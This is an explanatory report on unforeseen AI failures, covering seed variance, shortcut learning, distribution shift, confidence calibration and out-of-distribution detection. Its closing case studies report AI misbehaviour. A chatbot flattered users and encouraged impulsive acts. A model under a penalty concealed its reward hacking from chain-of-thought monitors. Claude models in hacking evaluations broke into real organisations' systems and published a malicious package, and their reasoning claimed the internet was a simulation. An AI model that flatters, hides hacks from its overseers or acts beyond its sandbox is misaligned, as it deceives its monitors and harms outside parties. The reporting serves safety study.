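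The problem persists. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times with the same data and starting parameters, changing only the seed. On audiobook recordings like those used in training, the share of words the six versions got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points. On volunteers' recordings from the Common Voice collection, it varied by 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the audiobooks did worst. When the researchers trained on about twice as much speech, and more varied speech, the seed had less effect on the accuracy gaps between groups of speakers, but still some.

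Larger models may be less arbitrary in this respect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger language models grew more alike across random seeds late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Agreement was weaker for rare words than for common ones, which suggests that models would vary more in unusual situations. Agreement also doesn't prove that the predictions are correct, because every copy may have learned the same mistake from the data.

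### Shortcuts

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a clue that happens to accompany the right answer in its data. D'Amour and his colleagues cite a 2019 study of a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions that worried them, so the ink helped to predict cancer in the training images. It would not help with a patient no doctor had examined. A problem is underspecified when a good rule and a bad one fit the data equally well. In the skin cancer study, the bad rule fit better, and more images of the same kind would not have helped.

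Language models can take shortcuts based on grammar. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) reports that a model which correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech as the real one.

To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers trained several models on about 21,600 statements in which each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or a city's country, had its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of statements correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern from another type of fact. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. With random words it did so only 13% of the time, so the answer about Paris is an extreme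 case. A careful designer would list "relies on the wrong clue" as a possible failure, but would be much less likely to think of the order of verbs and adverbs as that clue.

### What the objective leaves out

Training reduces whatever error the designers measure. If they have a requirement that they do not measure, they have no assurance that the system will meet it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American model for deciding which patients should receive extra care. The developers used the cost of each patient's healthcare as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because of inequalities in American society, Black patients had much lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias, but they did not foresee that their choice of measure would introduce it.

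A longer objective may not solve the problem, because people tend to leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. One of Khlaaf's examples is the requirement that a self-driving car move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety analyst would add that the car must not enter a lane if this would force other road users to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Most human drivers would take a condition like this for granted. Khlaaf concludes that a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still be unsafe.

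### New inputs and new abilities

Distribution shift can make a list of failures out of date even if nobody alters the model. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were about equally accurate for the familiar cameras, but their accuracy differed markedly for the new one. A clinic that buys a new type of camera could therefore change how reliable its diagnoses are.

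Designers can add a new camera to their list once they think of it, but equipment, patients and habits will change over the years. Using a model can also change its inputs, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out. If a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down a quiet road, the road will no longer be quiet, and the app's records will be wrong.

The system's abilities may surprise its designers too. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, and in doing so it also learns to translate, do arithmetic and write programs. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some abilities are hard to predict because smaller models all perform about the same, and then the abilities appear suddenly in large models.

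Some of this suddenness comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then correct with probability p^10, which is about 0.1% if p is 0.5, 35% if p is 0.9 and 90% if p is 0.99. Someone who counts only fully correct answers will see a sudden jump even if the model has been improving steadily. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that better measures remove some, but not all, of the irregularity. The surprises matter for safety because a designer who believes that a model can't write a working program has no reason to list the damage such a program could do.

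### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, he explains that the most vulnerable systems are both complex, so that failures in different parts can interact in ways nobody planned for, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A nuclear power plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, since the dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

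Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together, the four failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow calls such accidents normal because he thinks systems of this kind will inevitably have them, although rarely.

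Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is poorly suited to accidents caused by combinations of failures. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that analysts generally consider failures one by one and may overlook important combinations. A machine with 1,000 parts that can each fail in one way has 1,000 single failures to examine, but about 41 billion possible combinations of four.

An AI system that runs programs, sends messages and passes work to other AI systems can be complex in Perrow's sense. It is also tightly coupled if no person checks one step before the next begins. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed attempts by groups of language models to solve problems in fields such as medicine, finance and coding. Many of the failures emerged only after the models had seen each other's answers. For example,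 a group might agree too early or suppress a correct answer that a minority had given. Testing each model on its own would not have revealed these failures.

Kroll and colleagues accept that accidents can happen when every part works as intended, but they argue that famous disasters happened because organizations failed to act on known hazards, and were not freak events. Perrow is closer to this view than the name of his theory suggests. He does not count Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as normal accidents, because large and avoidable mistakes caused all three. A company that blames an AI failure on complexity should therefore have to show that the interaction was unforeseen, just as TEPCO had to answer for its engineers' calculation.

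### A safety standard with a place for the unknown

ISO 21448, an international standard for car makers published in 2022, explicitly allows for scenarios nobody has listed. It deals with cars that are dangerous although nothing has broken, while the older ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the cause may be an incomplete requirement or a technical limitation, and the danger appears when a particular circumstance triggers it. ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

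| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an empty road in good light, which the car handles safely | Area 2: low sun that blinds the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: a scenario the team has not thought of, which the car would handle safely | Area 3: a scenario the team has not thought of, in which the car would behave dangerously |

Engineers try to make the known hazards in area 2 less likely to cause harm and to find the unknown ones in area 3. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which describes a pedestrian braking system, explains that an unknown hazardous scenario becomes a known one when engineers discover it in testing. They can then change the design or restrict where the car may drive.

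Designers can't list the unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3) in advance or see how many remain. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) says that engineers must assess known scenarios explicitly but need statistical tests to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. It adds that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Finding a thousand very rare hazards could therefore improve a car's safety less than finding a single common one. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the SOTIF standard suggests for evaluating the remaining risk.

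In a learned system, a known scenario can also contain unknown failures. A team may have listed cyclists at dusk and tested the car on them without realizing that it fails to recognize a cyclist carrying a ladder.

### Forecasting an opaque system

An opaque system can still be predictable in some respects. An insurer can forecast the number of claims without knowing who will make them, and AI developers can do something similar with scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to small models, that relate a model's average error to the resources used in training. A simple version is

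L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computation and L₀, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the small models. L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the final loss of its model GPT-4 from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It did not need to know what any of the parameters did.

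Predicting performance on particular tasks is much harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Lourie and colleagues, found that performance on a task usually did not follow a predictable scaling law, and that a law that held in one set-up could fail in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites their finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. It also reports that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, which helps a developer compare two models but not predict which abilities a lower loss will bring.

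Even a perfect forecast of a model's average loss would leave out most of what a safety engineer needs. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), scaling laws describe average behaviour and may miss rare failures and distribution shift. Suppose a model makes a disastrous mistake on one token in a million, adding 10 to the loss on that token. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, so a developer who looked only at the scaling curve could not tell this model from a safe one.

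Theorists have also forecast whole classes of failure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, and so might disable its own vision instead of cleaning. The paper calls this reward hacking, and also lists distribution shift and harmful side effects as problems. Developers today can read that list, so not every case of reward hacking is an unknown unknown.

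A developer who expects reward hacking still doesn't know which flaw in the reward a particular system will exploit, when, or how much harm will follow. Naming this class of failure gives her a known unknown to investigate, much as "Disease X" gave health officials something to prepare for but no pathogen to test patients for.

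## Can a model recognise inputs it was not prepared for?

Machine learning researchers often use "unknown unknown" in a narrower sense. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* uses it for an example on which a model is confident but wrong, which is more clearly called a confident error. In the same usage, a known unknown is an example on which the model has low confidence, so a person can check the answer.

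Confidence here is a number that a model computes along with its answer. A model that is "unaware" of an error has assigned high confidence to a wrong answer. In the general sense of "unknown unknown", the designer is unaware, and either kind of unawareness can occur without the other. The table gives examples for a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs.

| | The designer has thought of this error | The designer has not thought of it |
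|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A blurred photograph | A dog in a lion costume |
| High confidence | A white dog labelled as a cat, after a tester has reported the problem | The same white dog, before anyone has noticed |

A confident error that nobody has foreseen is the worst kind, because there is no low confidence score or warning from the designer to make anyone check. If a model's confidence always fell on unfamiliar inputs, developers could pass those inputs to a person without having to list them beforehand, which would be a general defence against unknown unknowns.

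Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020), in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, describe a problem closer to the general sense of the term. Community health centres without CT scanners may record lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia. A model trained on their records has no category for lung cancer, and its developers may not know that one is missing. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to suspect a hidden category if a model still performs badly after training on much more data, and then to collect a new kind of measurement, such as scans. Their method assumes that the model's confident answers are correct, so it would miss a patient whose cancer looked just like asthma in the existing records.

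### How a classifier becomes sure of a wrong answer

A classifier computes a score for each class it knows. Its final step, called softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_K)),

where s_i is the score for class i and K is the number of classes. Suppose a photograph scores 8 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for rabbit. The three exponentials are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probability for cat is 2,981 / 2,991, or 99.7%.

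The calculation is the same if the photograph shows an aeroplane. Softmax has no "none of these" option, so it divides all the probability among the known classes. It also uses only the differences between the scores, so scores of 0, −6 and −7 would still give 99.7%. That figure means that cat scored much higher than dog or rabbit, but cat may still be a very poor fit.

Nothing in training ensures that an aeroplane will get similar scores for all three animals. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model trained to separate cats from dogs learns whatever features help with that task. If an aeroplane happens to have some of those features, the model may confidently call it a cat.

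### Paying people to find confident errors

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studies a classifier meant to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. If the classifier catches 95% of hateful pages, an inspector has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that it wrongly passed as harmless, because about 20 of them will be hateful and the classifier will miss one. Inspectors can find errors faster by reading the pages on which the classifier is unsure, but then they will not see its confident errors.

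The researchers therefore paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong.

The first version worked poorly because workers sometimes waited hours for human judges to tell them whether they had succeeded. When the researchers showed workers the classifier's answer immediately, the workers mostly submitted harmless pages misclassified as hateful, which were easier to find. The researchers then set a separate task for each type of error and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

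For comparison, student interns checked a random sample of pages spread evenly across the confidence levels. They found errors in 9% of the pages for hate speech and 16% for a second classifier, which detected adult content. Among the workers' submissions, the rates were 27% and over 25%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, since workers could see the classifier's answer before deciding what to submit. More impressively, in a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless.

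The errors also had something in common, since a new model trained on some of them could tell offensive pages from harmless ones among the rest. But a model trained on the workers' errors did badly on the interns' errors, and vice versa, so the two methods found different weaknesses.

### Searching for white dogs

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated part of the search for unknown unknowns. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the model may rely on it and confidently label a white dog as a cat.

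Their program starts with new pictures that the model has confidently labelled as cats. It groups pictures with similar features and confidence scores, then asks a person for the true label of one picture at a time. A bandit algorithm, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, decides which group to draw from. A gambler has to divide her coins between machines that have paid well and machines she has hardly tried. The algorithm handles the same trade-off by taking each group's average success so far, adding a bonus that is larger for groups it has seldom sampled, and choosing the group with the highest total.

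The researchers tested this on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They trained the model on half of them, after removing every black cat and every dog that was not black, and searched the other half. The program could request the true labels of 20% of the pictures that the model had labelled as cats with more than 65% confidence. It drew often from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and less often from a group of white cats, which the model usually labelled correctly. It outperformed random selection, a search of the least confident answers, and a search of the pictures least like the training data, even though this last search used training data that the program did not have.

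The method depends on errors occurring in clusters and on the available features being good enough to tell those clusters apart, assumptions that Lakkaraju and colleagues state openly. The program can also search only pictures that somebody has already collected. It found the white dogs because the test collection contained them, and without those pictures it would have reported no problem. The Mechanical Turk workers had more freedom because they could submit any page on the web.

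The bandit algorithm also tends to return to groups where it has already found errors. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that it gets as much reward for a fifth example of the same mistake as for the first example of a new one. In their test on pictures of cats and dogs, the best bandit strategy mostly found tabby cats near a cage. They proposed rewarding a search for how much of the test data lies close to an error it has found, so that another example of a known mistake adds little reward.

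Retraining can remove some of these errors once they are found. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) asked people and a larger language model to describe the pattern behind a small model's confident errors and write new training examples. After retraining, the small models made 19% fewer confident errors on average, so most remained. Examples written by the larger model reduced the errors by 22%, and those written by people reduced them by 16%.

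### Errors that a model is expected to make

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In symbols, if Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct one and P̂ the model's confidence, then

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

A calibrated model is wrong about 30% of the time when its confidence is 70%. This is a problem for studies that count every error above 65% confidence as an unknown unknown. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, argue that such a search may find only the errors that the model's own scores predicted. They propose dividing the number of errors found by the number expected:

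ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the cases checked.

A model that labels 100 pictures with 70% confidence should get about 30 wrong. If a search finds 30 errors among them, the ratio of observed to expected errors is 1 and the search has revealed nothing new. At 99% confidence, about one error is expected, so finding five gives a ratio of 5, and the model is probably overconfident about pictures of that sort.

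The objection is right, and it applies to much of the early work. Developers could respond by calibrating their models, but a model that is calibrated on average can still be badly overconfident on one kind of input. A common calibration method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant before softmax. Dividing scores of 8, 2 and 1 by 2 reduces the confidence in the top class from 99.7% to 92.6%. Developers choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on a set of labelled examples. Suppose a model then labels 1,000 pictures as cats with 95% confidence and is right about 950 of them. It is perfectly calibrated on these pictures, even if the 50 errors are all the white dogs in the collection. At 95% confidence, we would expect 2.5 errors on those 50 dogs, so the model makes 20 times as many errors on them as its confidence implies.

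In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) therefore calibrated their image classifiers before searching for errors. They looked for pictures on which an unusually small change to the pixels, given the model's confidence, changed its answer. This search found errors at a higher rate than the confidence scores predicted, so calibration had not removed the clusters.

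### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to test whether an input resembles the training data. A detector scores each input for familiarity, and if the score is below a threshold, the system declines to answer or alerts a person.

The simplest detectors treat low confidence from the classifier, measured by its softmax probability, as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Others use the features the network computes just before its final step. They measure how far an input's features are from the average for each known class, allowing for how much the features normally vary, and reject inputs that are far from every average.

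Li and colleagues argue that neither confidence scores nor feature distances measure whether an input is of a kind the model was not trained on. A confidence score shows how sure the model is about which known class to choose. A model trained on cats and dogs will be unsure about a photograph containing both, although both are familiar, and may be sure of its answer when shown an unfamiliar aeroplane. A feature distance shows whether an input looks unusual in the features the model has learned, which may not include the ones that matter. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, and then showed it dogs. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, the distance measure rated the familiar one as more familiar only about 54% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

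They also tested confidence-based detectors on 14 larger image models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A detector that ignored the image would accept 95% of both, so these were better than chance, but they still missed most of the unfamiliar images. In a test with text, they accepted more than 92% of unfamiliar examples from one source and more than 95% from another, about as many as if they had ignored the input. The second figure is less worrying because those examples involved the same task as the training data, and the model could often have answered them correctly.

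A model can be given an "anything else" class and trained on examples of it, but it may still fail on inputs unlike those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as belonging to neither class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. To supply examples resembling every future surprise, a designer would have to anticipate most of those surprises.

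Another remedy, training the model to be unsure about a large set of unrelated images, improved detection on most tests. But it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar objects, which a useful model should still recognise. Larger models trained on more varied data were better at detecting unfamiliar images, but even the largest one tested could not separate some of them from familiar ones, however its features were used.

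Some recent detectors use language models to supply examples of unfamiliar things. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes a system in which one model generates category names and another, which handles both text and images, proposes labels for things outside the familiar categories. The resulting list can be much longer than one a designer would write, but it is still limited to things that a model trained on existing text and pictures can name.

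Developers can also try to predict how accurate a model will be on a whole set of unfamiliar data, without judging each input. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods for doing this, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some changes in the data, such as artificial damage to images, but not for all the complicated changes that occur in real use.

### When can a detector be learned?

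Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. The algorithm trains only on familiar inputs and is then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation considered.

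Recognising unfamiliar inputs has been proved impossible without restrictions on the situations considered. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the same picture could be either. Detection can still be impossible when they don't overlap, because a finite set of examples doesn't show where the familiar region ends. Indoor photographs of cats, for instance, don't show whether outdoor cats count as familiar.

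Detection becomes possible when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. For a standard type of neural network, it is also possible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and only finitely many inputs exist. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but this is of little practical help because an algorithm relying on it might have to see nearly every possible familiar photograph first. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

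Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They allow the amount of training data needed to vary from one situation to another, instead of requiring a single limit for all. Under this weaker standard, detection is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance apart, though not always if they merely don't overlap. When the distance is known, the detector can accept every input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate.

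This helps explain why detectors can do well on tests that pair very different sets of images, yet often fail to recognise dogs as unfamiliar after training on cats. To get the guarantee, a developer has to know the minimum distance in advance, but that distance depends on inputs nobody has seen yet.

### Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can write "I don't know", because its softmax covers tokens. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why models often fail to do so. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9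 = −0.8. Training that bases rewards only on whether answers are right also makes calibration worse. Developers can train a model to admit ignorance, but it may then decline questions it could have answered correctly.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how likely their answers were to be right. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The nine-point gap understates how poorly the models judged their own answers, because they were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, and these errors partly cancelled out in the averages.

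To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers had the models guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die. The models then gave the probability that their guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the researchers checked these probabilities against official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

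Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on this test. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence, was 3.7 percentage points for reasoning models and 15 for ordinary chat models. Reasoning and chat models guessed lifespan almost equally well, at 54.2% and 52.8%, so the reasoning models were mainly better at judging their own answers.

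A developer who checks only a model's uncertain answers will miss some errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that language models can give false answers with high certainty even when they have the correct information. *HACK* (2025) found that such errors persist in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

Judging a single answer is also easier than judging a long task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Most models could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete, but all overestimated their success, even after seeing their failures. Their decisions were roughly rational given these inflated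 estimates, so they accepted too many contracts. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more contracts and made more money. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they could do, although successive Claude models did improve.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied harder programming tasks, which typically required changes to several files. Each of three models attempted 100 tasks, and a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. The last two columns of the table show how often a successful attempt received a higher estimate than a failed one, compared with 50% for guessing.

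| Model | Estimated success, after seeing the finished work | Actual success | Successes ranked above failures, after seeing the work | Same, before work began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% | 64% |

Seeing the finished work did not improve the estimates and may have made them slightly worse, though the differences between the last two columns are too small to be sure. In one case, a reviewer approved a one-line repair that had failed, with 85% confidence, because it looked plausible. When the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs instead, it found that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information, and its estimate fell to 25%.

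Instructing the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. But it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, so subtracting a constant would have worked about as well.

Consulting several models is not a safe alternative. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When asked to look for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, but 38% of those shared predictions were right.

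## Which AI failures surprised the people who built the systems?

Neither models nor detectors reliably flag unfamiliar situations, so developers still have to think of most dangers themselves. The six cases below, from 2013 to 2026, show how well they have done this and are ordered roughly from the best foreseen to the least. In one, a company had trained its staff for the situation that led to a death. In another, researchers found the result highly surprising even when they saw it on a list of possible results.

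### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified her as the car approached.

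| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
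| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded the earlier positions, so it never detected that the pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. The designers also did not include crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian.

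The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that the car would brake violently at false alarms. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the car could brake, it would have needed to start braking roughly two seconds before reaching the pedestrian to stop in time. The design did not allow hard braking just to soften a collision, so the car had only begun to slow gently when it hit her at 39 miles per hour.

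Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

Uber could have foreseen most of this. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and the operators' training covered jaywalkers. Psychologists had long known that people who supervise a machine stop paying attention. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Later tests suggested that Volvo's system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The least obvious flaw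 was that the software discarded an object's earlier positions, and nobody had corrected this during the 50,000 trips. Uber corrected it after the crash, when it also added jaywalking to the software.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

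OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the probable cause of the sycophancy. Developers train a model like GPT-4o partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards those with high scores. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it is safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

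An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 90% of the total and approval for 10%, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If quality counts for 60% and approval for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody meant to reward it.

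OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

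Yet OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic had also reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that human raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. The failure and its likely cause had therefore been in print for eighteen months. But OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, so the people deciding on the release had only a vague complaint to go on. OpenAI was also late to notice how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which made flattery more dangerous than it would have been a year earlier.

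### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of trouble such as reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts also accidentally affected the written reasoning.

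Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

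If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the ones the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning alone would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, which suggests the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The evidence is limited to one small run that was not part of any product, and the model was still mentioning most of its hacks at the end.

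Other researchers had closely predicted this result. In 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) reported that OpenAI models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their intentions and continue to cheat. Google's own safety researchers also knew the danger well. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list norms about the chain of thought among the main achievements of their team at Google DeepMind. The penalty, however, reached text it was never meant to affect. Google came across the effect when it went back to an existing run to estimate what training on the reasoning does, and it gives the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

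### Hacking exercises on the real internet

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack by giving them "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. In 2026 the company found that some of these exercises had gone beyond their fictional targets and into the real world. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

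A fuller account followed in September, when Anthropic published an assessment of alignment, the degree to which a system behaves as its developers intend, covering four incidents. An outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into systems belonging to real organisations. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The seven runs involved each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

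In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were mostly operational failures. Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its reasoning, so it seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September because it had been based largely on the models' own statements.

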